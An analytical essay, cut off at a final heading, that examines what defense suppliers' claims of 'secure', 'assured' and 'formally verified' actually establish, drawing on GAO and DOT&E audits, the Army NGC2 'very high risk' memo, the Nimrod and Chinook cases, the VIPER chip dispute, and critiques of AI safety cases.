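GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-19-128, 2018) compared officials' confidence in their weapons' security with what testers had found. The auditors reviewed the Defense Department's own security tests from 2012 to 2017, mainly of major weapons in development, and interviewed the people who ran the programs.

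Testers had found weaknesses in nearly all of the systems that could endanger the mission. They often took control with simple tools and went unnoticed. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Poor passwords and unencrypted communications were partly to blame. In one test, the team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another program had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment.

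Many program officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one agency could not cite test results to support this and instead listed the security controls they had installed. A list of controls is weak evidence because a gap in one can defeat another. GAO described a system that limited what each user could do but sent passwords across its internal network unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and then do anything the administrator could.

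Other officials dismissed some test results as unrealistic. That criticism was fair when testers started with access that an outside attacker would have had to gain first. But testers also work under short schedules and safety rules, and National Security Agency officials told GAO that real adversaries face no such limits. GAO did not name the weapons, for security reasons, so outsiders cannot compare the findings with what the suppliers had advertised.

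DOT&E's more recent *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would meet in combat. Six could, two partly could and four could not, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. In the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) had passed. The higher pass rate is poor evidence of improvement, because 12 is a small sample and these are different systems from the earlier ones. DOT&E also lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, and in some tests the testers were not allowed to attack certain networks or subsystems.

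DOT&E also sends teams into military exercises to attack fielded networks as enemy hackers would. It supported more than 70 such assessments in fiscal 2025. On nine missions, teams tested the physical security of facilities, and at several they found weaknesses that opened a way into the networks. Progress included Navy ships reporting more of the simulated attacks than before. But the office kept finding that connections between systems magnify local weaknesses, so a flaw in one minor application can endanger everything it connects to.

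### The Army's command network

The Army designed Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to link soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and to let AI tools draw on data from all of them. It has four layers: radio and satellite links, computing hardware and cloud services, a shared data layer, and the applications that soldiers use.

In July 2025 the Army awarded $99.6 million over 11 months to a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software, to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. The team included Palantir and Microsoft. General James Rainey described a relationship with industry "built on shared purpose, speed, and trust" in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Anduril promised a "proof-of-concept" showing that its software left units better connected and informed.

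The division first used the prototype in live-fire training in mid-September 2025. Anduril later wrote that the exercise "proved that NGC2 works under operational conditions", in an article that the website Soldier Systems reposted as *How Anduril and the Army Are Rewriting Fire Missions with NGC2*. Howitzer crews fired 26 missions, and by Anduril's account those using the new artillery software were digitally ready in under 30 seconds. They fired the first round 12 hours after the team installed a beta version of the software.

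*Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the exercise tested only a narrow artillery task and left testing against jamming for later events. Tom Keane, an Anduril engineering executive, told the outlet that, regardless of the award's wording, "we are treating this as a production system."

Anduril's claims concerned speed and function, and the company cited no evidence about security. An Army official had already supplied some. On September 5, seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo on the prototype. Chiulli was the chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the authorizing official for NGC2. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*, reported its contents for Reuters:

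- Any authorized user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system did not log what users did, so nobody could trace misuse.
- It hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and each of three others had more than 200 possible weaknesses still to be assessed.

Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access. The memo warned, "We cannot control who sees what." Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

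The counts are the least informative part. Scanning tools flag many weaknesses that turn out to be harmless or unreachable, so someone has to assess them. The missing access limits and logs are more serious because they are basic. The Orange Book required a record of each user's actions at C2 and enforcement of clearances at B1, and the Army prototype had neither four decades later.

### How Anduril, Palantir and the Army replied

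Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program", and that the team had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. The memo was four weeks old by then, and software can change a lot in that time.

A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That can be true without addressing the memo's concerns about the whole system. The code flaws that Reuters described were in other companies' applications, and the missing access limits and logs were faults in how the assembled system worked. Palantir's shares still closed 7.5 percent lower that day.

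Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the team had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He also said Palantir's cloud service, on which NGC2 relies, might receive a continuous authority to operate the following week, which would let the company release updates faster.

In a written statement, Garciga had described the work more cautiously, as "triaging" vulnerabilities and putting "mitigations in place". A mitigation reduces a risk but may not remove the flaw. The trade site Executive Gov carried the statement under a stronger headline, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025).

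### Scaling up in 2026

The Army kept testing the system, and its test command found progress across all four layers when it evaluated an exercise held in January and February 2026, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). But the testers had not fully stressed the communications links, and they left a review of system vulnerabilities to later events. GAO also noted that the Army had rated the prototypes as low technical risk. The Army regarded Anduril's work as a larger version of something it had already built. That bears on whether engineers could deliver the system, not on whether an attacker could get into it, so the rating does not contradict Chiulli's.

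The next large exercise, in May, included cyber and electronic attacks modeled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In that June announcement, the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer for the whole network, with Palantir still a partner. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reported that Lockheed Martin, which had built a parallel prototype for the 25th Infantry Division, would now help install Anduril's data layer there.

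In late July, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" after a ten-day exercise with about 10,000 soldiers in the Mojave Desert. Brent Ingraham, the Army official in charge of acquisition, spoke of the need to act with "speed and acceptable risk", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "functional but not optimized". DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that soldiers liked the live location tracking but had trouble with overheating hardware and unreliable connections.

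By August, officials were describing a much stricter security process. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control programs, said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. Security teams keep scanning afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

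These checks directly address Chiulli's complaint about unreviewed applications. They matter more as the system grows, and it now combines over 40 applications from more than 60 vendors. The officials Axios quoted said less about the other complaints. Ellis described a simpler login backed by layered controls, which vendors designed after soldiers struggled to type long passwords in combat gloves. Nobody quoted in the article explained whether the system now limits users by clearance or logs what they do. Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

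### Failed assurance or a successful early review

The Army says the memo shows early review working as intended, and good evidence supports this. The authorizing official found fundamental problems within weeks, while the system was still a prototype and engineers could change it cheaply. Garciga defended frank communication with vendors, and the Army now lists Chiulli, who wrote the memo, as acting chief information officer, so its bluntness does not seem to have harmed Chiulli's career.

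But the review found a failure that had already happened. The team had put outside applications into the system before the Army assessed them, and Chiulli blamed a lack of oversight as well as bad code. Calling NGC2 a prototype also understates how exposed it was. In mid-September 2025, Breaking Defense found that parts of the division in Korea, on the southern border and in the Middle East had begun to receive equipment and logins, and that the system was starting to take in real-world data for training. If any user can open any file, the harm starts once the system holds real files, even if the contract calls it a prototype.

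I therefore think the failure was in the control over what entered the system, and the later review deserves credit for finding it. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* described programs that left known weaknesses open for years, and the reported response here was fast by comparison.

It is harder to tell whether the repairs worked. The accounts of the repairs come from Anduril and Army officials, all of whom wanted the program to continue. Army Cyber Command assessed the system's defenses during the past year's testing, but its commander's statement to Axios gave no results. GAO's audit examined user needs, schedule and cost, and DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report has no chapter on NGC2. By contrast, before the Air Force expanded an outsourced computing service from a few bases to the whole department, its cyber commander asked DOT&E to assess the risk and used its findings when approving the expansion.

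Waiting for such a test would also have carried risk, because WIN-T, the older network that NGC2 replaces, was not safe either. WIN-T had been fielded in 11 of the Army's 32 combat brigades when Carrier Management (2016) reported that it had major cyber vulnerabilities. The Pentagon had approved its full production the previous June. A fair estimate of the change in real risk would compare both networks under the same attack, but neither the Army nor the companies have publicly cited such a comparison.

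NGC2 is moving from prototype to fielded system one layer at a time. In September 2026, III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the communications and computing layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, Anduril won another contract, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The first $162.8 million will extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. I Corps is due to receive all four layers, including the data and application layers where Chiulli found the faults.

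## "Assured"

An official who signs an authorization to operate accepts a risk. The word "assured" implies that somebody has also shown the risk to be acceptably low. Suppliers and officials use the word in three ways, and a buyer who sees it on a slide cannot tell which one is meant. Sometimes it means that there is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in stated conditions. Sometimes it means only that a process was completed, in which a contractor delivered the documents, a board met and an official signed. And sometimes "Assured" is part of a product's name, which a program office can choose before anyone has tested the product and keep regardless of the test results.

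### A small assurance case

In the earlier hypothetical example, the supplier claims that release 2.1 of its detector finds at least 90 percent of vehicles in drone video shot in daylight over open ground, with one named camera, from below 3,000 meters. Leaving aside the limit on false alarms, the argument for that claim has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
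|---|---|---|
| The software found enough vehicles in the test | It found 920 of 1,000 marked vehicles | The 1,000 vehicles were not independent examples |
| The test footage resembles what the unit will film | A log of sites, dates, heights and weather | Testers filmed only in summer, and the unit is going somewhere with snow |
| People marked the vehicles correctly | Two people marked each clip separately, and a third settled disagreements | The markers skipped vehicles they could not see clearly |
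| The unit has the software that the testers ran | The digital fingerprints of the files match | The company retrained the model after the test |

The count must exceed 900, because at exactly 900 the plausible range starts at about 88 percent. At 920, the range is about 90.3 to 93.7 percent, all of which meets the claim.

Now suppose the 1,000 vehicles came from 50 clips, each showing a convoy of 20. Vehicles in one clip share the same light, dust and camera angle, so the software tends to find them or miss them together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of vehicles in a clip and ρ measures how alike the results within a clip are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, and the test provides about as much information as 208 independent vehicles. The plausible range widens to roughly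 88 to 96 percent, so the test no longer supports the claim of "at least 90".

The software hasn't changed and the count of 920 is still correct, but the reviewer has broken the link between the evidence and the claim. Engineers call a fact that breaks this link a defeater, and it can come from outside the specialty of the people who wrote the case. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an article on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security", gives an example from self-driving cars. A safety case claims that the car has a safeguard for every hazard its engineers identified. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could install an update that changes how the car interprets sensor data. This is a security weakness, but it defeats the safety claim, and reviewers who think only about accidental faults may never ask about it.

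An assurance case is only as good as the search for facts that would defeat it. The people who write the case are poorly suited to lead that search because they usually want the system approved.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refueling and reached a duct carrying very hot air, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic extinguisher. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the hazard in stages.

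The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before, that was meant to find hazards like this one. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". His executive summary, reprinted by Parallel Project Training as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organizations let the safety case through.

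BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies had designed the aircraft and its modifications, did the first two phases. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The ministry's project team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

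In November 2004, four months before the safety case was completed, a section of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod. The rupture might have defeated the case, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". By then the case had been under way for more than three years, and it cost over £400,000 in all, according to a passage of the Review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

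The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is real evidence about common faults but much weaker evidence about a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot duct, especially on an aging aircraft being flown harder than before over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The ministry had the signatures and the documents but no sound argument. The Nimrod would still have counted as "assured" under the definition from Kapusta and colleagues, which requires only that the relevant people are confident and have accepted the case.

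Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. This assumes that officials would have acted on the finding, but he had 30 years of records to draw on, and the hazard was already on BAE Systems' own list. The fuel was already near the duct, but the safety case wasted the best opportunity to find the danger and gave officials a reason to stop looking. In its response, BAE Systems (2009) expressed deep regret and wrote that it had already learned from the mistakes in its safety review.

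In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally, not only the Nimrod's. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents, often to justify their invoices. Auditors checked that the process had been followed, not that the argument was sound. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base had helped write their safety case, and few there knew it existed. Years earlier, an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard several of the same complaints about railway safety cases.

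Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give operators and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". Authors who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect support for that answer, but to show how its risks are controlled, they must first find them. A risk case for the vehicle detector would start with a search for situations in which it misses a civilian car.

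### The Chinook engine software

The Chinook Mk 2 shows a different failure, because its testers did object. The Mk 2 was a transport helicopter with a new digital system, FADEC, that controlled fuel flow to its engines. The Ministry of Defence's own test establishment at Boscombe Down would not recommend the aircraft for service because it could not verify the FADEC software. A contractor had recorded 486 anomalies after examining less than a fifth of the code. The ministry argued that the code did not suit that method of analysis and that its maker had tested it in other ways. The RAF brought the Mk 2 into service in late 1993 with weight restrictions.

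On June 2, 1994, a Chinook Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. No inquiry has established that software caused the crash. Accident investigators found no evidence of an engine fault, but the helicopter carried no flight recorders that might have settled the question. Two senior RAF officers found the pilots grossly negligent, and in 2011 the government set that finding aside after a review by Lord Philip, a retired Scottish judge.

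The record establishes that the ministry completed its release process without the technical assurance its own testers wanted. A passenger told only that the helicopter had been cleared for service would not have known that Boscombe Down had objected. The evidence does not show that the code was deadly, though the episode is often told that way. Most of the 486 anomalies may have been harmless, and software that testers cannot verify may still work.

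### Two programs with "Assured" in their names

Two US Army programs for positioning, navigation and timing have "Assured" in their titles. The Dismounted system, DAPS, is a handheld device that combines an encrypted military GPS signal with other sources of position and time. The Mounted system, MAPS, serves several pieces of equipment on a vehicle from one source. Both are supposed to keep working when an enemy jams GPS, which drowns out the faint satellite signals, or spoofs it, which feeds the receiver false signals so that it reports the wrong position. In 2021, DOT&E described their purpose as giving ground forces "trusted" information where GPS is weak or unavailable.

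In Inside GNSS's *U.S. Army Taking a Layered Approach to PNT*, one of the Army officials in charge says that a device combining several sensors "can cut through significant spoofing and jamming and continue to navigate". Testers can check this claim, although "significant" doesn't specify how much jamming.

The public results on DAPS favor the Army. Its second-generation device was more effective than the older handheld receiver under both jamming and spoofing, according to DOT&E findings reported in C4ISRNET's *Handheld navigation tool for US Army deemed effective against jamming* (2024). DOT&E's *Dismounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (DAPS)* records that the Army held the operational test in November 2023 and approved full production in August 2024.

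According to DOT&E's earlier entry on MAPS, the system also did better than its predecessors where GPS was degraded or denied, in a limited test with soldiers in 2021. A full operational test followed in February 2024. During fiscal 2025 the Army approved full production and finished fielding the second generation to its Stryker brigades, which use wheeled armored vehicles. DOT&E then took MAPS off its oversight list in July 2025, saying that development had stabilized and no significant upgrades were under way.

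That was good news for the program, but it was a decision about oversight, not a finding about performance. The Army still planned to test MAPS separately on its armored brigades' vehicles in early 2026, before deciding whether to field it there. A separate test is sensible because conditions differ between vehicles, but with MAPS off the list, DOT&E no longer oversees that test.

DOT&E's vocabulary is also easy to misread. DOT&E's *Mounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (MAPS)* calls the 2024 test "adequate" to inform the production decision, which is a judgment of the test rather than of how well MAPS performed in it. DOT&E put its assessment of MAPS's performance, including whether the system can withstand cyberattack, in a classified report, and it did the same for DAPS. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since an enemy could use the details.

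The public evidence supports a narrower claim than the promotional one. *Next-Gen Assured PNT systems reach Army units* (Nesaw, 2025) described MAPS data as "highly accurate and resilient" when the Army announced the system's fielding. The published findings show that both systems outperform the equipment they replace, but not how strong a jammer has to be before either one fails. Still, these programs are evidence against assuming that a flattering name hides a bad product.

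### "Safety cases" for AI models

AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering in recent years, and some specialists in that field object to how they use it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, call the practice "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that the companies' versions of "safety" and "safety case" depart from established military standards, and that this matters most when the companies sell to the military.

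Their argument starts from the safety case, which has traditionally had to show that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a setting described beforehand. "Safe enough" means that the system meets a threshold set in advance. Engineers express some of these thresholds as safety integrity levels. A safety function at the lowest level may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

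Such figures are demanding. Suppose a unit relied on the vehicle detector as the safeguard against striking civilian cars. A detector that may miss one vehicle in ten would only just reach the lowest level. Testers would need about 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a miss to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000 times.

Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the AI companies' frameworks. Google DeepMind's refers to a "robustness target" that the company bases on a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target, not determine what the target is. Other proposals would support the claim that a model does not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define catastrophe or give a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject general tests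 of a model's abilities as evidence of safety, because how well a model solves puzzles reveals little about how well it will pick military targets. They point out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

Part of the dispute is about who should decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. A company that sets its own threshold and then certifies that it has met it is both measuring the risk and deciding how much is acceptable.

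They expect this to mislead "duty holders", the defense term for the people responsible for managing a risk. An official who reads "safety case" may reasonably assume that the supplier has followed the military's methods, and may approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". This is plausible, and the Nimrod project team showed that officials can approve a safety case without examining it. But Nimrod also complicates their argument, because an established defense contractor produced a traditional safety case for a specific aircraft under military regulations, and using the term correctly still did not protect anyone.

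Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly answer that the Nimrod team failed to follow the method, whereas the AI companies have changed it. A reviewer with a proper standard can at least point to the 40 percent of hazards that were still open, which isn't possible when the standard has no list of hazards and no threshold.

### What AI assurance frameworks can do

The defense framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed meets several of these objections. It ties its main claim to a defined scope of use and builds on the military's system-safety standard, which Khlaaf and Myers West cite as a model. Its goal is the absence of unacceptable risk, not all risk, which is close to Haddon-Cave's idea of a risk case.

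The framework also addresses the problem of documents that are written and then ignored. Its three phases are preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Each program must write a plan for the maintenance phase, and a system's assured status depends on continuing checks, at set intervals or after particular events. The framework also combines the findings of separate specialist reviews into a single written argument, where a gap between them would be easier to see.

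Kapusta and colleagues argue that their framework would speed up fielding, mainly because developers would know from the start what evidence they need. That is plausible, since problems found late in testing are expensive. But they also expect programs to reuse existing safety, security and ethics documents to avoid repeating tests. Reuse is efficient when the old tests match the new claim, but otherwise it is the kind of paper archaeology that Haddon-Cave complained about. They leave templates and worked examples to future work. They also leave the meaning of "unacceptable" to each program's requirements, policies and tolerance for risk, so the framework does not specify who should set the threshold.

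Any assurance framework depends on whether engineers can produce good evidence about a learned component. The most encouraging results come from Assured Autonomy, a research program that DARPA began in 2017. Several teams worked on an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centerline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI* (Fremont et al., 2020) used a flight simulator to search automatically for conditions, such as the time of day and the weather, in which the system failed. This automated part of the search for defeaters in an assurance case, and it found cases in which the aircraft strayed far from the centerline or left the runway altogether. Tracing the causes and retraining the network removed several of the failures but not all of them.

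In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer and colleagues (2020) assumed that some failures would remain. They added independent monitors and simpler, more thoroughly checked components that could take over when the monitors detected trouble. In their demonstration, the system kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. Zhao describes the same approach as a shift from "safe AI" to the "safe use of AI", in which engineers base as little of the safety argument as possible on the network, the part they understand least.

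Both results are research demonstrations, not evidence about any fielded system. The safety property was also easy to measure, because other sensors can check whether an aircraft is near the centerline. It is much harder to build a monitor that checks whether a general-purpose model has summarized an intelligence report correctly, because it would need a way to determine what a correct summary contains. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection therefore applies most strongly to general-purpose models, for which suppliers often have not specified a task, an operating environment or a tolerable rate of failure. It is much weaker for a narrow system like the taxiing aircraft, where engineers can specify all three and then try to disprove their own safety claims.

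## "Formally verified"

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every case, including combinations no tester would think of, so "formally verified" is potentially the strongest claim a software supplier can make. It is also among the hardest for a buyer to examine, because few contracting officers can read a machine-checked proof.

### What a proof establishes

A formal verification result has the form "if assumptions A hold, every behavior of model M satisfies specification S". The model is a mathematical description of the system, such as its program or circuit, and the specification must also be mathematical. In a lecture, Harrison (2008) set out four layers: the actual system, the design model, the formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof connects only the design model and the formal specification. People still have to judge whether the model matches the actual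 system and whether the specification matches what users need.

Suppose a drone must stay within 1,000 meters east of its base. It flies at up to 20 meters per second, reads its position once a second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. The software's only rule is to brake as soon as a reading is 940 meters or more.

If a reading is below 940 meters, the drone can fly at most 20 meters before the next one, so it is still short of 960. If that next reading is 940 or more, the drone brakes. Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/2b meters, which at the top speed of 20 is 400/10, or 40. The drone therefore stops before 1,000 meters. This proof covers every starting point below 940 meters and every speed up to 20, which no number of test flights could do.

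If an enemy sends false GPS signals that shift the reading 150 meters to the west, the drone can be 1,050 meters from base while its GPS reads 900, and it will keep flying. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the reading equals the true position. The engineers could prove a version that allows for errors of up to 10 meters by braking at 930, but somebody would still have to judge whether errors would stay within 10 meters when an enemy is interfering.

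A false assumption is only one way for a proved system to fail.

| Gap | How it could defeat the geofence |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | It limits distance but not altitude, and the drone climbs into an air corridor |
| False assumption | The position reading is wrong |
| Unverified part | Camera software that nobody verified overwrites the stored position |
| Faulty compiler or hardware | The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, leaves out the check |
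| Later change | A heavier payload cuts braking to 4 meters per second squared, so stopping takes 50 meters and the drone can reach 1,010 |

People can also make mistakes while producing the proof. Engineers usually write designs in fairly informal language, and whoever translates them into logic may misunderstand them. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) adds that it is easy to give a theorem prover the wrong input or misread its output.

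Proofs still have value despite these gaps. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* argues that the purpose of verification is to reach ever higher levels of assurance, not perfection. The geofence proof rules out errors in the braking arithmetic, so reviewers can focus on GPS.

### A British chip with a "proven correct design"

In the 1980s the Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) designed VIPER, a microprocessor for jobs in which a fault could kill people. *Formal Specification of the VIPER Microprocessor in HOL* (Pygott, 1990) gives weapon arming, aircraft controls and nuclear reactor instruments as examples. Ordinary processors suited this work badly because their manuals were ambiguous and chips with the same part number sometimes behaved differently. RSRE kept VIPER simple, made it halt when it detected an error, and planned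 from the start to have the design formally verified.

The sales claims for VIPER went beyond what had been proved. RSRE's director, Nigel Hughes, called it "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to an article from The Independent reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991). The ministry licensed Charter Technologies to develop software for the chip. In a 1988 advertisement, Charter's managing director, Digby Dyke, offered "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". That April, a defence minister told Parliament that he expected the military to use VIPER in critical equipment delivered from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

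### Where the chain of proof broke

Two accounts let readers compare these claims with the work. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes the proofs Cohn carried out at the University of Cambridge for RSRE. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the whole project for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*.

RSRE described VIPER at four levels. The top level defines how each instruction changes the memory and registers, as a programmer would see it. The major-state level splits an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block level describes the main units, including the one that does arithmetic, and the gate level is the circuit design that the manufacturers produced. To show that the circuit does what the top level requires, RSRE needed proofs linking each level to the next.

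| Levels compared | Evidence that they match |
|---|---|
| Top and major-state | A hand proof, which Cohn found to be invalid, then her complete machine-checked proof |
| Major-state and block | None, because the researchers abandoned this step |
| Top and block | An unfinished machine-checked analysis by Cohn |
| Block and gate | Simulation, with no proof that the tests covered every case |

Cohn's complete proof took six months and more than a million steps of inference. While working on it, she found errors in RSRE's major-state description. In one, the processor checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one it had just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have this fault, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. A proof about RSRE's description therefore revealed little about the chips. The proof did not examine the arithmetic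 either, since both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit. Cohn wrote that VIPER could not usefully be called "verified" on the basis of this proof alone.

The block level was harder because RSRE had supplied it partly as drawings. Cohn had to turn them into logic, with some guesswork, and at first swapped the names of two lines. The flawed version gave plausible results, and she noticed the error only by chance. She then worked out what the block model does for every type of instruction. She did not go on to prove that these results match the top level, because she lacked the resources and a mathematical library for strings of bits. For addition, the top level cuts a 34-bit sum down to 32 bits, and the block level does the same to a 33-bit sum. The answers look the same, but nobody proved it, and other cases were much less obvious.

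To check the gates, RSRE used a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so a simulation with one input at 0 and the other marked "unknown" covers two cases at once. With enough unknowns in the right places, engineers can cover every input with far fewer tests. The method found errors in the manufacturers' early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

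Brock and Hunt found that RSRE had never proved that its 6,000 or more test patterns covered every case. The arithmetic unit was also too large to test this way as a whole, so RSRE tested 4-bit slices of it and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the full 32 bits.

Even an unbroken chain of proof would not have covered some of the features that made VIPER attractive for dangerous jobs. The top-level specification left out resetting the chip from outside and halting when the memory failed to respond. RSRE knew this, but including these features would have required a very different way of writing the specification.

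### Cohn's warnings and the NASA review

Cohn was exasperated by exaggerated marketing of her work, according to a memoir of the Cambridge computer scientist Mike Gordon, *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994), 28 February 1948* (2018). In her article, she objected to the advertisement's wording because logic can prove things about a description of a chip but not about the chip itself. She allowed that this might just be loose language. She was harsher about another promotional text, which presented the gate-level design as "proven" to conform to the specification, and wrote that this "could be called a false claim".

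She also asked suppliers to state which levels a proof connects, which features it leaves out and which conditions it assumes. Her own analysis assumed that nobody reset the machine during an instruction and that no errors were being signaled at the start. Such assumptions appear in the theorem but are easily left out of brochures. She warned that the results could be catastrophic if people took the promotional claims as a guarantee against design failure. She disclaimed expertise in reliability, but guessed that this kind of abstract correctness contributed relatively little to the safety of real systems, which also depends on staff, training and mechanical parts.

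Brock and Hunt interviewed the VIPER team in April 1989 and concluded that the chip "has not been formally verified". They added that it had been through extensive simulation and informal checking, which is verification in the traditional engineering sense. Hunt had designed a rival verified processor, and the review repeatedly uses that processor's successor as the standard of comparison, so he was not a neutral judge. But RSRE's project leader, John Kershaw, wrote the foreword and agreed that the proof was incomplete in several areas.

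Kershaw's claims about VIPER became more modest even as the evidence for them improved. In *Dependable systems using `VIPER´*, Kershaw (1989) described "a complete chain of proof" between the gate-level designs and the specification. In *VIPER project*, Kershaw (1990) described "a partial proof of correctness". Meanwhile, in August 1989, RSRE had used a new tool to check the gates of its latest chip, and confirmed all of the design except some comparators that were too large for the tool.

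### The lawsuit

By 1990 RSRE had passed the claim to Charter, and Charter had passed it to Teknis, an Australian company that was using VIPER in a railway signaling system. Teknis threatened to sue the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to a Computer Weekly article that Windley (1990) passed on to other researchers in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Cohn had given RSRE a critical report in May 1988, but Charter said it did not see her findings until mid-1989, after Teknis had started work. The ministry called it a matter of "interpretation of the words used to describe the dependability" of the chip.

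In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that it had carelessly given Charter false information about what the chip could do and how well it would sell. Charter said that nobody had proved the design and that it had wasted money and staff time as a result. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 to cover the ministry's legal costs if Charter lost. Charter stopped trading on May 2, dropped the case and prepared for liquidation, so no court decided whether the claim of proof was false. RISKS Digest records that Dyke, whose company had brought the case, blamed the losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts. He had advertised the same proof to customers three years before the suit.

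Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister, gave Parliament the ministry's position that May. He described "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, but pointed out that nobody had found an error in the design, and he considered it the best processor available for safety-critical work. Yet the ministry was not using it in any safety-critical computer system, according to Hansard (1991). VIPER was a commercial product by then, but it had not become the fielded military system ministers had predicted. The Australian railway had gone too far with its own system to switch easily.

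### The dispute over "proof"

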